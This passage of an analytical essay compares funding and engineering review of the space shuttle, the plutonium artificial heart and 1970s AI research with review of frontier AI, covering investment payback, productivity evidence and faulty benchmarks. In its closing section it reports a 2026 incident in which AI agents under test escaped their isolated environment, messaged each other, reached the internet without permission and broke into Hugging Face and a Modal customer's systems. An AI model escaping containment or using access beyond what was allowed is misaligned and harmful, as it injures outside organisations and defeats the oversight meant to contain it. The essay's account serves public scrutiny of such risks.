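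The auditors' most practical advice was that Congress could keep the option of returning to expendable rockets if the shuttle's costs grew too much. This would have been inexpensive insurance, but NASA would have had to maintain an alternative that it had already dismissed as unrealistic and had spent only about one and a half person-years studying.

### How often a shuttle would fail

When NASA calculated in its 1972 plan how many shuttles it needed, it assumed that it would lose no more than one in the first 1,000 flights. The auditors doubted this and compared the shuttle with other aircraft, though they admitted that none closely resembled it. The loss rates of commercial airliners and of the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, each suggested one or two losses in 581 flights, and that of the F-111 military aircraft suggested about twelve. The shuttle's actual loss rate would have produced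 between eight and nine.

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that people in the programme disagreed enormously about the odds of such an accident.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
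|---|---|
| NASA management | about 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's planning assumption in 1972 | 1 in 1,000 at most |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Actual record, including Columbia in 2003 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA lost two in 135 flights. If flights were independent, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, and about 39 per cent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Two losses don't show that the engineers' estimate was exactly right, but for practical purposes they rule out the managers' estimate.

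The best evidence before the accident also favoured the engineers. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure for a mature design, and that special care might bring it just below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". As Feynman noted, it is unclear whether they meant the figure was close to 1 or ought to be.

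Feynman found that the officials' confidence came from a habit of relaxing the rules. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of the rings on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which tests showed a ring would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers never meant the seals to erode, so the damage was a warning that nobody understood what was happening.

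Something similar happened with the main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration treats a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA officials began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. They then limited some blades to 1,375 seconds of running time, though inspectors had already found a crack at that point. NASA was much more careful with its flight software, which an independent group tested as a suspicious customer would. Feynman praised this work and warned NASA to resist management proposals to cut the tests.

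These failings also affected the crew's consent. Feynman thought astronauts, like test pilots, should know the risks they take, and he criticised NASA for encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of the Challenger crew, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher. People who agree to a risk of 1 in 100,000 have not agreed to one of 1 in 100, so the value of the crew's consent depended on the accuracy of figures from NASA, which wanted them to fly.

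Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure their funding, or may have sincerely believed what they said. He thought NASA owed the citizens who paid for it enough honesty for them to decide wisely how to use their limited resources, even if the government then withdrew its support.

### A heart that ran on plutonium

The goal of the artificial heart was much easier to defend. In 1964 Congress set up a programme at the federal National Heart Institute, which offered contracts to universities and companies. According to Shelley McKellar's *Negotiating Risk* (2013), a history of the attempt to build a nuclear-powered version, four design studies estimated that roughly 12 per cent of the about 700,000 Americans who died of heart disease in 1963 might have been candidates for a replacement.

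Powering the artificial heart was among the hardest problems. The designers wanted it to work for ten years with no tubes or wires through the skin. Harding explains that any wire that permanently crosses the skin creates a risk of infection. Batteries of the time needed recharging several times a day, and surgeons would have had to replace them every two years. Plutonium-238 stays hot for decades, and its heat could expand a gas to drive a small engine that pumped the blood.

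Plutonium was also chosen because the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was keen to find peaceful uses for it. William Mott, who led its heart project, said that his staff were always looking for "new problems to match with our solutions". He and the National Heart Institute could not agree on who should run the work or how to do it, and from 1971 the government paid for two rival programmes.

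The commission's design used 60 grams of plutonium and replaced the whole heart. The institute's design used 120 grams and assisted the patient's own heart. In February 1972 the surgeon John Norman implanted the institute's pump in a calf, where it worked for eight hours until a tube kinked. The institute announced the achievement to the press and published a long report describing substantial progress. Mott was not a neutral judge, but he had a point when he called the report charlatanism. Its author, Lowell Harmison, had helped to develop one of the devices he praised in it.

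That summer the institute, now the National Heart and Lung Institute, asked a panel of ten outsiders to consider the wider consequences. The panel consisted of three physicians, two economists, two lawyers, a sociologist, a priest who worked on ethics and a political scientist. None specialised in artificial hearts, and most admitted knowing very little about how the devices worked. They asked how many patients needed such a heart, whether there would be enough devices for everyone who needed one, what they would cost and what life with one would be like. They also discussed the conditions for human experiments and informed consent, though McKellar thinks they did so only superficially.

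The panel's answers were favourable on most points. It recommended continued funding for mechanical hearts in general and judged plutonium the best available power source. Plutonium would free the patient from external equipment, and the chance of an accident or crime involving the capsule seemed remote.

### The people around the patient

The panel worried most about radiation. The plutonium gave off mostly alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop, but it also emitted gamma rays and neutrons that would pass out of the patient's body. American guidelines allowed members of the public 0.5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose) and nuclear workers 5 rem. The panel expected patients to receive about 55 rem a year. Their spouses would receive between 0.7 and 9 rem, depending partly on whether the couple shared a bed, and the medical staff who implanted the hearts could exceed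 the limit for nuclear workers. Scientists knew little about the effects of low doses over many years.

A dying patient might reasonably accept this, and the panel acknowledged that the patient's family might too, but strangers had not made that choice. One radiation scientist told the panel that his main worry was sitting in economy class between two people with plutonium hearts on a flight across the Pacific.

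The problem grew with the number of patients. If a tenth of the candidates counted in the design studies had received the 60-gram heart, surgeons would have been implanting about half a tonne of plutonium every year. Each operation might have been a good decision for the patient, but together they would have put plutonium in homes, aircraft and car crashes across the country. Some panel members doubted that weighing total benefits against total risks was an ethical way to decide.

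The panel concluded that the benefits of the plutonium heart appeared to outweigh its risks. But it recommended against implanting one in a human until scientists had established that it posed no significant risk of injury to people other than the patient, since they would bear that risk involuntarily. Experiments on animals could continue. The panel also called for more work on batteries. It feared that once human implants began, even as experiments, nobody would be able to control their spread.

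Willem Kolff, who led the heart research at the University of Utah, objected that some of the necessary data could come only from human tests. Mott said the panel was preoccupied with the nuclear system and questioned whether its members were technically competent. This was a fair complaint about their knowledge of engines and pumps, but the panel was right to be sceptical of the engineers' claim that the capsule was indestructible, because no experience supported it.

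### Why the plutonium heart was dropped

McKellar argues that political and social worries about radiation, at a time of scandals over faulty medical devices, ended the plutonium heart despite its builders' confidence in it. The National Heart and Lung Institute adopted most of the panel's recommendations at once and stopped supporting nuclear power sources. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission said it would phase out its own project over three years, and its officials admitted that questions about public acceptance had partly influenced the decision.

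But her own evidence suggests that the project might have failed an ordinary review anyway. Norman implanted plutonium-powered pumps in fifteen calves between 1972 and 1974, and on average they lived less than 48 hours. Clarence Dennis, who took over the institute's programme, called the experiments unproductive and extravagant. The institute had spent more than $14 million on contracts with six companies, while the commission had spent $3.5 million on a contract with one. Dennis thought the institute should have rejected some of the engines at the start. Seven outside engineers and physicians who reviewed the commission's device in 1974 could hardly imagine anything with so many gears and bearings running for ten years without service.

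Kolff kept lobbying, and a later review by bioengineers and medical researchers recommended that the work continue, but the budget office gave it no money. It is hard to say how much this decision was due to fear of plutonium and how much to a shortage of funds for a machine that did not yet work. Kolff never received any plutonium. He ran his pump on an electric motor instead, and one calf survived for 35 days.

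Plutonium-powered pacemakers fared better than the plutonium heart, which would have needed more than a hundred times as much plutonium. Surgeons in the United States began implanting the pacemakers in 1973 and stopped when a lithium battery offered the same working life at less cost and risk.

### Hearts without plutonium

Other artificial hearts did reach patients. The first, in 1969, kept a 47-year-old man alive for 64 hours until surgeons could find a donor heart, but he died of an infection 32 hours after the transplant. The law changed before the next famous case. A government committee found that faulty medical devices had contributed to more than 700 deaths and 10,000 injuries in the 1960s, and in 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate devices according to risk. Artificial hearts went into the highest-risk class, which requires expert review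 before a device goes on sale.

In 1982 Barney Clark received a Jarvik-7, an artificial heart that ran on compressed air, at the University of Utah. The surgeons needed approval from the FDA and the hospital's review board, whose concern was the patient's safety and consent. Clark lived for 112 days. Harding reports that five people received the first Jarvik heart and one lived for 620 days, but two had severe strokes, and all five eventually died of infections or blood problems. Review in advance could ensure that the experiment was reasonable and that the patients understood it, but not that the heart would work.

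In 1988 the federal heart institute announced that it would stop funding the fully implantable artificial heart. Within months it reversed the decision under pressure from senators, including Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch, whose states were home to some of the researchers. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, published a study of the programme that compared the likely cost of the hearts with the length and quality of life they might give. Heiss and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison for the shuttle, where the benefit was cheaper satellites.

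The artificial heart programme has still not achieved its original aim of 1964, a reliable replacement that lasts a lifetime. In 2024, surgeons at the Texas Heart Institute began a small trial of a new design that pumps blood with a single spinning rotor and keeps patients alive while they wait for a transplant. The programme also led to a more successful device, the ventricular assist device, which supports a failing heart instead of replacing it. Harding says that surgeons have implanted more than 15,000 left-sided devices, and that more than half of the patients are alive after seven years. A funder who had insisted on the original goal might have missed the ventricular assist device.

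### Whether ordinary review was enough

Supporters of both projects made large claims, though none quite amounted to a promise to save or transform humanity. Nixon said the shuttle would turn the space frontier into "familiar territory", and the backers of the heart set out to outdo the moon landing. But it was NASA's forecasts of flights per year, dollars per pound and failures per flight that did the damage. They sounded like ordinary engineering, and all were wildly optimistic. In his autobiography, which Inference quotes, Feynman wrote that NASA apparently had to exaggerate how cheap, frequent and safe the flights would be to win over Congress.

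Auditors could check the shuttle's figures, but they could not have checked a promise to open the space frontier. They discredited the estimate of $160 per pound of cargo within fifteen months, and they doubted the projected number of flights eight years before the first one. Ordinary review detected the shuttle's problems, but its warnings did not change the decision. The country had already started building, and there were always other reasons to carry on.

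The space shuttle needed little approval beyond funding review. Congress paid for it, and NASA's own readiness reviews decided whether each flight was safe enough. For the artificial heart, an independent panel, hospital boards and eventually a federal regulator each had a say in whether surgeons could implant one. So the premise that people asked only for funding review and the usual care for safety fits the shuttle better than the heart.

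Risk to outsiders raised the demands on both machines, though unevenly. With expendable rockets, ground staff could destroy a rocket that went off course before it hit a town. NASA planned to give this job to the shuttle's crew, which accounted for part of a $1.4 billion difference in estimated costs between the shuttle and its rivals. GAO doubted that the ground staff would become unnecessary, but it raised this as a question about money. The risk to outsiders was addressed more directly when NASA planned to carry plutonium power supplies for missions to other planets, and the range safety officer studied the chance of an accident that would spread radioactive material. Feynman later drew on that study, and the managers' claim that success was "necessarily" almost certain comes from NASA's own document for the same analysis.

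With the plutonium heart, the response went as far as a ban on human implants. The panel found that the benefits seemed greater than the risks, but still refused because it wanted proof in advance that people who had not agreed to the risk would be safe. If ordinary justification means that a project's total benefits outweigh its total risks, the panel required more than that, and the heart is a precedent for special justification.

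Defenders of the ordinary standard can reasonably reply that the panel applied a familiar safety rule, not a new test for artificial hearts. The limit of 0.5 rem applied to members of the public whatever the source of the radiation, and the plutonium heart would have exposed the patient's spouse to more than that. The panel left researchers free to develop hearts with other sources of power.

The reply works because radiation experts had already agreed on a limit, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether a device exceeded it. If AI also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, a reviewer who wants to treat it like the artificial heart needs a limit that is also agreed on and measurable.

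## Applying ordinary funding and engineering review to AI

Britain put AI through an ordinary review in 1972. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an opinion from outside the field. It chose Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey in 1973 with replies from four other scientists.

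The council had a stake in the outcome. Researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council seems to have worried about the cost. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that it steered Lighthill before he began. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The council's interest is a reason to read Lighthill's arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

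### What Lighthill found

Lighthill (1973) sorted AI research by purpose in the *Lighthill Report*. He used "advanced automation" for work that aimed to replace people in particular tasks, and judged it like any other automation, by asking whether conventional engineering could do the job better, which it often could. Programs could read printed letters with some difficulty, but handwriting seemed out of reach, and he thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". His best example of success was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of a chemical compound from laboratory measurements. It worked because its developers had given it a great deal of detailed chemical knowledge.

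He judged computer models of the brain and nervous system as work in biology and psychology. They had produced no breakthrough, but they had helped psychologists discard theories that could not be made to work.

Lighthill put the remaining work under "building robots", which included chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks on a table as well as actual robots. These systems did no useful job and were not meant to explain how brains work. Their builders defended them as a bridge between automation and brain research, but Lighthill thought they had contributed too little to either. After 25 years, the best chess programs played at the level of a good club amateur.

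Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets longer. A program that has ten choices at each step must check a million sequences to search six steps ahead and a trillion to search twelve. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further. The programs that coped did so because programmers had specified which choices were worth trying, so he concluded that the intelligence came from the programmers.

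Lighthill also compared the field's forecasts with its results. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check what earlier forecasters had promised before believing new forecasts. Any reviewer can do the same with very little effort and without understanding the technology.

### Four replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended the work that Lighthill had dismissed. In his view it was basic research into the mechanisms that make intelligent behaviour possible, and the other two kinds of work depended on it for ideas and trained people. He thought wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. But he admitted that most British work in this area was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and he advised against immediately spending a large sum,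 such as £1 million.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views. He compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight rather than for its own sake. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill but objected to judging AI as a whole. He thought the label covered such varied activities that it would be disastrous either to cut off support for all of them or to give all of them privileged access to money.

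Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on theoretical psychology at Edinburgh, proposed three questions for any technological project in AI: what exactly it was meant to achieve, what resources it would need, and how likely it was to succeed. For a scientific project, he asked which sciences it would enrich. The technological questions cover three of the four things an ordinary review considers. He raised the fourth, risk, only in his last sentence, where he feared that automation developed without regard to the study of the mind would injure society. Neither Lighthill nor the other respondents gave much attention to the people a successful AI programme might harm, which was understandable when machines could barely stack blocks.

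John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". He thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main scientific aim, which was to study problem-solving itself, whether a person or a machine did it. But McCarthy also criticized colleagues who published papers announcing that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Others invented general schemes for intelligence and predicted dates for what these would achieve, and he wished they would express their hopes in a "more guarded form". McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would get well beyond amateur level by 1978, and he lost.

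### What the review cost Britain

The British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but the next large programme did not begin until the early 1980s, when the government's Alvey programme funded AI alongside other computing. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, remembers a drastic worldwide fall in funding.

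Haigh doubts that Lighthill's attack on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse. Membership of the AI special interest group at the ACM, the American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The accounts of collapse and growth may both be accurate, because a few famous laboratories could have lost funding while many smaller groups started work. Membership also reflects interest in a field and is a poor measure of its funding.

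Lighthill's judgement of feasibility has held up fairly well up to 2000, the date beyond which he refused to speculate. Nobody had built a general-purpose intelligence by then. Handwriting recognition, speech recognition and translation work well in 2026, largely through learning from huge amounts of data, an approach that neither he nor most of his opponents defended. The four AI researchers who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, by 1975 all preferred programming explicit rules. An accurate review can therefore still do harm if the funder responds by letting its expertise disappear. Sutherland's modest proposals, such as sending young researchers to American laboratories, would have kept some of that expertise for much less than £1 million.

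### What American researchers promised

At the end of 1972, McCarthy was drafting reasons for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to keep funding AI, and his own laboratory at Stanford in particular. He described the ultimate goal as programs with all the intellectual abilities of human beings. He did not know how far away they were, because researchers had not yet identified all the problems they would have to solve. He thought the field might need only one stroke of genius or many discoveries, so he put human-level intelligence between five and five hundred years away. He compared AI to physics and chemistry, which also take a long time.

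McCarthy's estimate was honest, but no result within a funder's lifetime could prove it wrong, so DARPA could not use it to decide how much to spend. DARPA could only judge whether his laboratory was making progress on the nearer aim, which he described as identifying and programming particular intellectual mechanisms.

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA supported AI generously in the 1960s with few specific objectives. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a clear military use. DARPA began to want interim reports and tangible results, and after one of its own panels raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill, it moved money away from robotics. The stricter review of American researchers had little to do with their results, since Congress was worried about the military's influence on universities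 during the Vietnam War.

A decade later, by contrast, some people wanted Congress to require NASA to rely heavily on AI to run its planned space station, hoping that this would force AI to advance more quickly. In *Statement to Senator Garn about AI in space*, Jastrow, McCarthy and Minsky (1984) advised Senator Jake Garn against the requirement, although all three were enthusiasts and two had worked in AI for more than 30 years. They wanted NASA to experiment vigorously with robots, including one that astronauts could also control remotely. But they said that neither AI programs nor robots were advanced enough for NASA to depend on them for specific tasks in the early 1990s, and that committing to do so would probably cause expensive delays.

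An ordinary review needs this sort of answer. The three men separated what might eventually be possible from what an engineer could rely on by a given date, even though this seemed to go against their field's interests. NASA's managers faced a similar choice over the shuttle's flight rate and gave Congress the optimistic figure.

### AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations. Researchers began using the phrase, by analogy with nuclear winter, in 1984, when some feared that businesses had become too excited about AI.

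The excitement about AI gave cause for worry. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and in 1983 DARPA had announced a ten-year, $1 billion plan called Strategic Computing. The plan was meant to give the armed services an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle and a system for managing battles at sea. Total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

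The National Research Council contrasts this programme with Apollo, which was mainly engineering on an established scientific base. DARPA's plan needed fundamental scientific advances, but it set milestones before anyone had made those advances, and the contractors struggled to meet the milestones. Many companies also found that a small change in the facts or in working practice could make an expert system useless. Sales of the special computers that ran much of this software collapsed. A later Communications of the ACM column by Haigh describes what followed as the real AI winter, a slump that lasted two decades.

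The contrast with Apollo also matters for the argument that AI research is ambitious engineering like the shuttle. Some of it is, but an agency that asks for a self-driving vehicle when nobody knows how to make a computer see a road is funding research but scheduling it like engineering.

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, said that researchers had promised DARPA too much and delivered far less. They felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. When funders eventually lose patience, they may cut funding for honest applicants too, which was Needham's worry about judging a whole field by its label.

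Overclaiming was only one of the causes. Even without it, cheaper general-purpose workstations would have ruined the makers of special AI computers, and the Mansfield Amendment would have reduced funding for basic research. But overclaiming made the cuts harder to resist, because researchers could not point to promises they had kept.

### Who asks the four questions now

Government councils and military agencies used to decide whether large AI projects went ahead. Most funding for frontier AI now comes from companies and their investors, who review projects differently.

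| Question | What a private investor usually asks | What nobody has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal worth having? | Will enough people pay for it? | Whether it is good for people who are not customers |
| Can it be reached? | Will the next model be good enough to sell? | Whether the claims about later models are realistic |
| Is it a good use of the money? | Will it earn more than other investments? | Whether society could get the same benefit more cheaply |
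| Is the risk acceptable? | Could the investor lose money, or the company face lawsuits? | Whether people outside the project accept the risk |

The last column needs some qualification. Some laws now require developers to assess particular dangers, and an investor may ask any of these questions out of conscience. But nobody has to vote on whether the country wants AI, as the American Congress did with the shuttle in 1972. If Alphabet's directors approve a data centre, they have no duty to consider whether the electricity would be better used elsewhere.

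Companies normally develop products without a public vote. A new car factory doesn't need one, because its owners lose their own money if the cars don't sell. The same defence applies to AI if private investors examine the spending carefully and bear the losses themselves, so it is worth working through the figures.

### A payback calculation

Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' plans for the year, which were 77 per cent higher than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans, so the total is probably too low. It covers all capital spending, including ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. The calculation below depends on these assumptions, none of which the companies have confirmed:

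- $500 billion of the $725 billion is for AI.
- The equipment earns money for five years and is then worth nothing. Chips may go out of date sooner, while buildings last longer.
- Investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the rate that Heiss and Morgenstern used for the shuttle.
- Half of all revenue is left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.
- Revenue is the same in each of the five years.

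The yearly sum that repays an investment of *C* over *n* years at a rate of return *r* is

*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

With *C* at $500 billion, *r* at 0.10 and *n* at 5, this comes to about $132 billion a year. Since only half of revenue is available to cover this cost, AI users would have to pay about $264 billion a year for the equipment bought in 2026 alone.

| Useful life of the equipment | Revenue needed if half is left over | Revenue needed if 30 per cent is left over |
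|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion a year | $670 billion a year |
| 5 years | $264 billion a year | $440 billion a year |
| 8 years | $187 billion a year | $312 billion a year |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent sellers of AI, are much less open about their revenue than the four companies are about their spending. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relied on a single unnamed source. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion. Annualised figures assume that revenue from a recent short period continues for a year, so neither company has necessarily earned the amount reported for it in any twelve months.

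The comparison leaves out other income. Microsoft and Google sell their own AI services, and Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. But the $135 billion also has to pay for older equipment. On the same assumptions, the 2025 spending requires about $149 billion a year, which brings the annual total for the two years of spending to $413 billion, about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earn.

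A threefold increase is conceivable. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, so it has more than trebled if Axios is right. Another year of similar growth would bring the two companies close to $413 billion. But if the four companies kept spending at the 2026 rate, the required revenue would keep rising until five years' worth of equipment was in use, when it would be about $1.3 trillion a year. The case for the spending therefore depends on a forecast of use, as the case for the shuttle did. NASA made its forecast before any shuttle had flown, whereas investors in AI have some growth to extrapolate from.

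If the forecast is wrong, shareholders will bear most of the loss. Some hold these companies' shares through pension funds and may never have thought about AI, but they accepted the ordinary risk of owning shares.

### What the money has bought so far

Revenue shows that customers are willing to pay, which is some evidence that the goal is worth having. It is weaker evidence that they are getting what they hoped for, because many are still trying AI out.

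Programming is the best place to look, because AI companies have put so much effort into it and programmers leave records of their work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. At the upper end of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match either, according to MIT Sloan's article on their work, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

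One possible reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and AI may have sped up these steps less. Programmers may also be writing small tools for themselves that they never release, in which case the figures understate the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see the delay between better tools and better results as normal. A reviewer who wants to know what the spending has achieved should still count releases and users rather than lines of code, because more code means more maintenance.

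Company profits follow a similar pattern. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The companies reported these figures themselves, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits. The question is also lenient, because a company that saved a few thousand dollars could truthfully report an effect.

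A reviewer applying the ordinary standard in October 2026 could approve many particular uses of AI based on the evidence, but would have to take the return on the whole build-out largely on trust. This does not show that AI is a bad investment.

### Whether a trained system can pass an engineering review

An engineering review checks a product against its specification. This requires tests and tolerances, the limits within which a part or result may vary. In 1972, Lighthill gave the example of a Smith's Aviation system that used conventional means to land aircraft automatically. The Air Registration Board would not certify it until the company had shown that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

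McCarthy replied that this was possible because the task was so restricted. Radio signals told the system exactly where the aircraft was, and the airport guaranteed that the runway was straight and clear. AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip, because the system would have to distinguish the strip from a road and might find cows on it. He was right, and such a system is difficult to review because nobody can list everything that might be on a dirt strip the way engineers can list everything that matters about a clear runway.

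Modern AI systems face situations like the dirt strip all the time. Developers train them on data, often because nobody could write out rules for each case. For example, there is no full specification of a good answer to any question a member of the public might type. Testers can measure how often a system succeeds on a sample of cases. This is a respectable method that engineers also use for parts, but it has two limits.

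The number of tests needed grows quickly as the tolerated failure rate falls. If a system passes *n* independent tests in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is easy. Showing that it fails less than once in ten million takes about 30 million, and a single failure means that even more are needed.

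The tests also have to resemble real use. Epic's sepsis tool did well on the company's own data and badly in hospitals, and more tests on the same data would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. A specification protects against this by stating the conditions in which a product may be used. A narrow AI system can be specified this way, for example to read chest X-rays of adults taken on certain machines, and ordinary engineering review can then handle it well. The developer of a general assistant would have to list and test each of its uses.

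### When the tests themselves are wrong

Funders and researchers need to agree on a test beforehand. DARPA learned this from a programme it began in 1971 to build a computer that understood continuous speech. The agency spent $3 million a year for five years. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest and may have met the target, but DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test. They disagreed about the result, and the agency ended the programme without the planned second stage.

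When DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers first agreed on how to evaluate the work, then held a test every year. Good techniques spread quickly, although critics thought the competition narrowed the range of ideas. The earlier, cancelled programme turned out to be more useful than it had seemed. Two of its former students, James and Janet Baker, founded Dragon Systems, which released a dictation program in 1997. The National Research Council traces that program's origins to their work at Carnegie Mellon.

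AI developers now use benchmarks, which descend from annual contests, as their main evidence of progress. Investors and journalists rely on them too, but some of the best known have proved faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real software problems, using automatic tests to check its answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed, 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of those audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

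The percentages imply a set of 500 problems, of which at least 82, or about 16 per cent, were faulty. On one of these, a system might write a correct solution and be marked wrong, or reproduce the expected answer from its training data and be marked right. These errors shift the score in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it. A three-point difference between two companies' models could easily be due to flaws in the test.

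Benchmarks outside coding have errors too. In June 2026 Epoch corrected FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch deserves credit for publishing this. Other engineers also have faulty instruments, and they calibrate each one against a known standard and recheck it at intervals.

An ordinary review could require the same of AI developers without treating AI as special. A reviewer can ask who wrote the tests, whether the system might have seen them during training, and when someone independent last checked the answers. A company that wants to sell a coding assistant to a bank could also run it on the bank's unpublished problems, with the bank's programmers marking the results. The bank would learn more from this than from a published score, and it would cost very little compared with a data centre.

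## Whether AI's possible harms set it apart

Ordinary review can handle a faulty benchmark or an optimistic revenue forecast, because engineers and investors have dealt with both before. The argument for the ordinary standard is weaker if AI can do harm that such a review cannot handle well. People who think it can usually point to one or more of six differences between AI and other engineering. The table compares AI with the shuttle and the heart on each difference and summarizes the evidence as of late November 2026.

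| Claimed difference | Shuttle and heart | Frontier AI | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It harms people outside the project | Both could, mainly once in use | Agents broke into other organisations during tests | Shown |
| One system has many uses | Each did one job | One model writes, programs and gives technical advice | Shown, but its effect on biological risk is disputed |
| It is easy to copy | Years of work for each shuttle, surgery for each heart | Anyone can download a published model | Shown |
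| Nobody could undo the harm | Governments ended both the shuttle and the plutonium heart | OpenAI shut down its agents after the worst known break-in | Forecast |
| It speeds up its own development | No | AI does much of the research work at some companies | Shown in part; a runaway process is a forecast |
| The worst case is far larger | Crews, patients and some bystanders | Possibly everyone | Disputed |

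### Harm to people outside the project

Rockets and plutonium-powered artificial hearts could both endanger outsiders, but mostly when people used the finished machine. A rocket could fall on a town, and a plutonium heart would have irradiated the patient's spouse. The panel that opposed human implants let the animal experiments continue, and a calf with a plutonium pump put hardly anyone outside the laboratory at risk.

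In 2026, by contrast, frontier AI harmed outsiders while its developers were still testing it. The largest known case began while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. In July, agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its messaging platform. They had also taken control of an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

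OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. It also admitted that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of the May findings, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

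The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request and published 91 pages on it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore could not establish why nobody had acted on the warnings in May and June.

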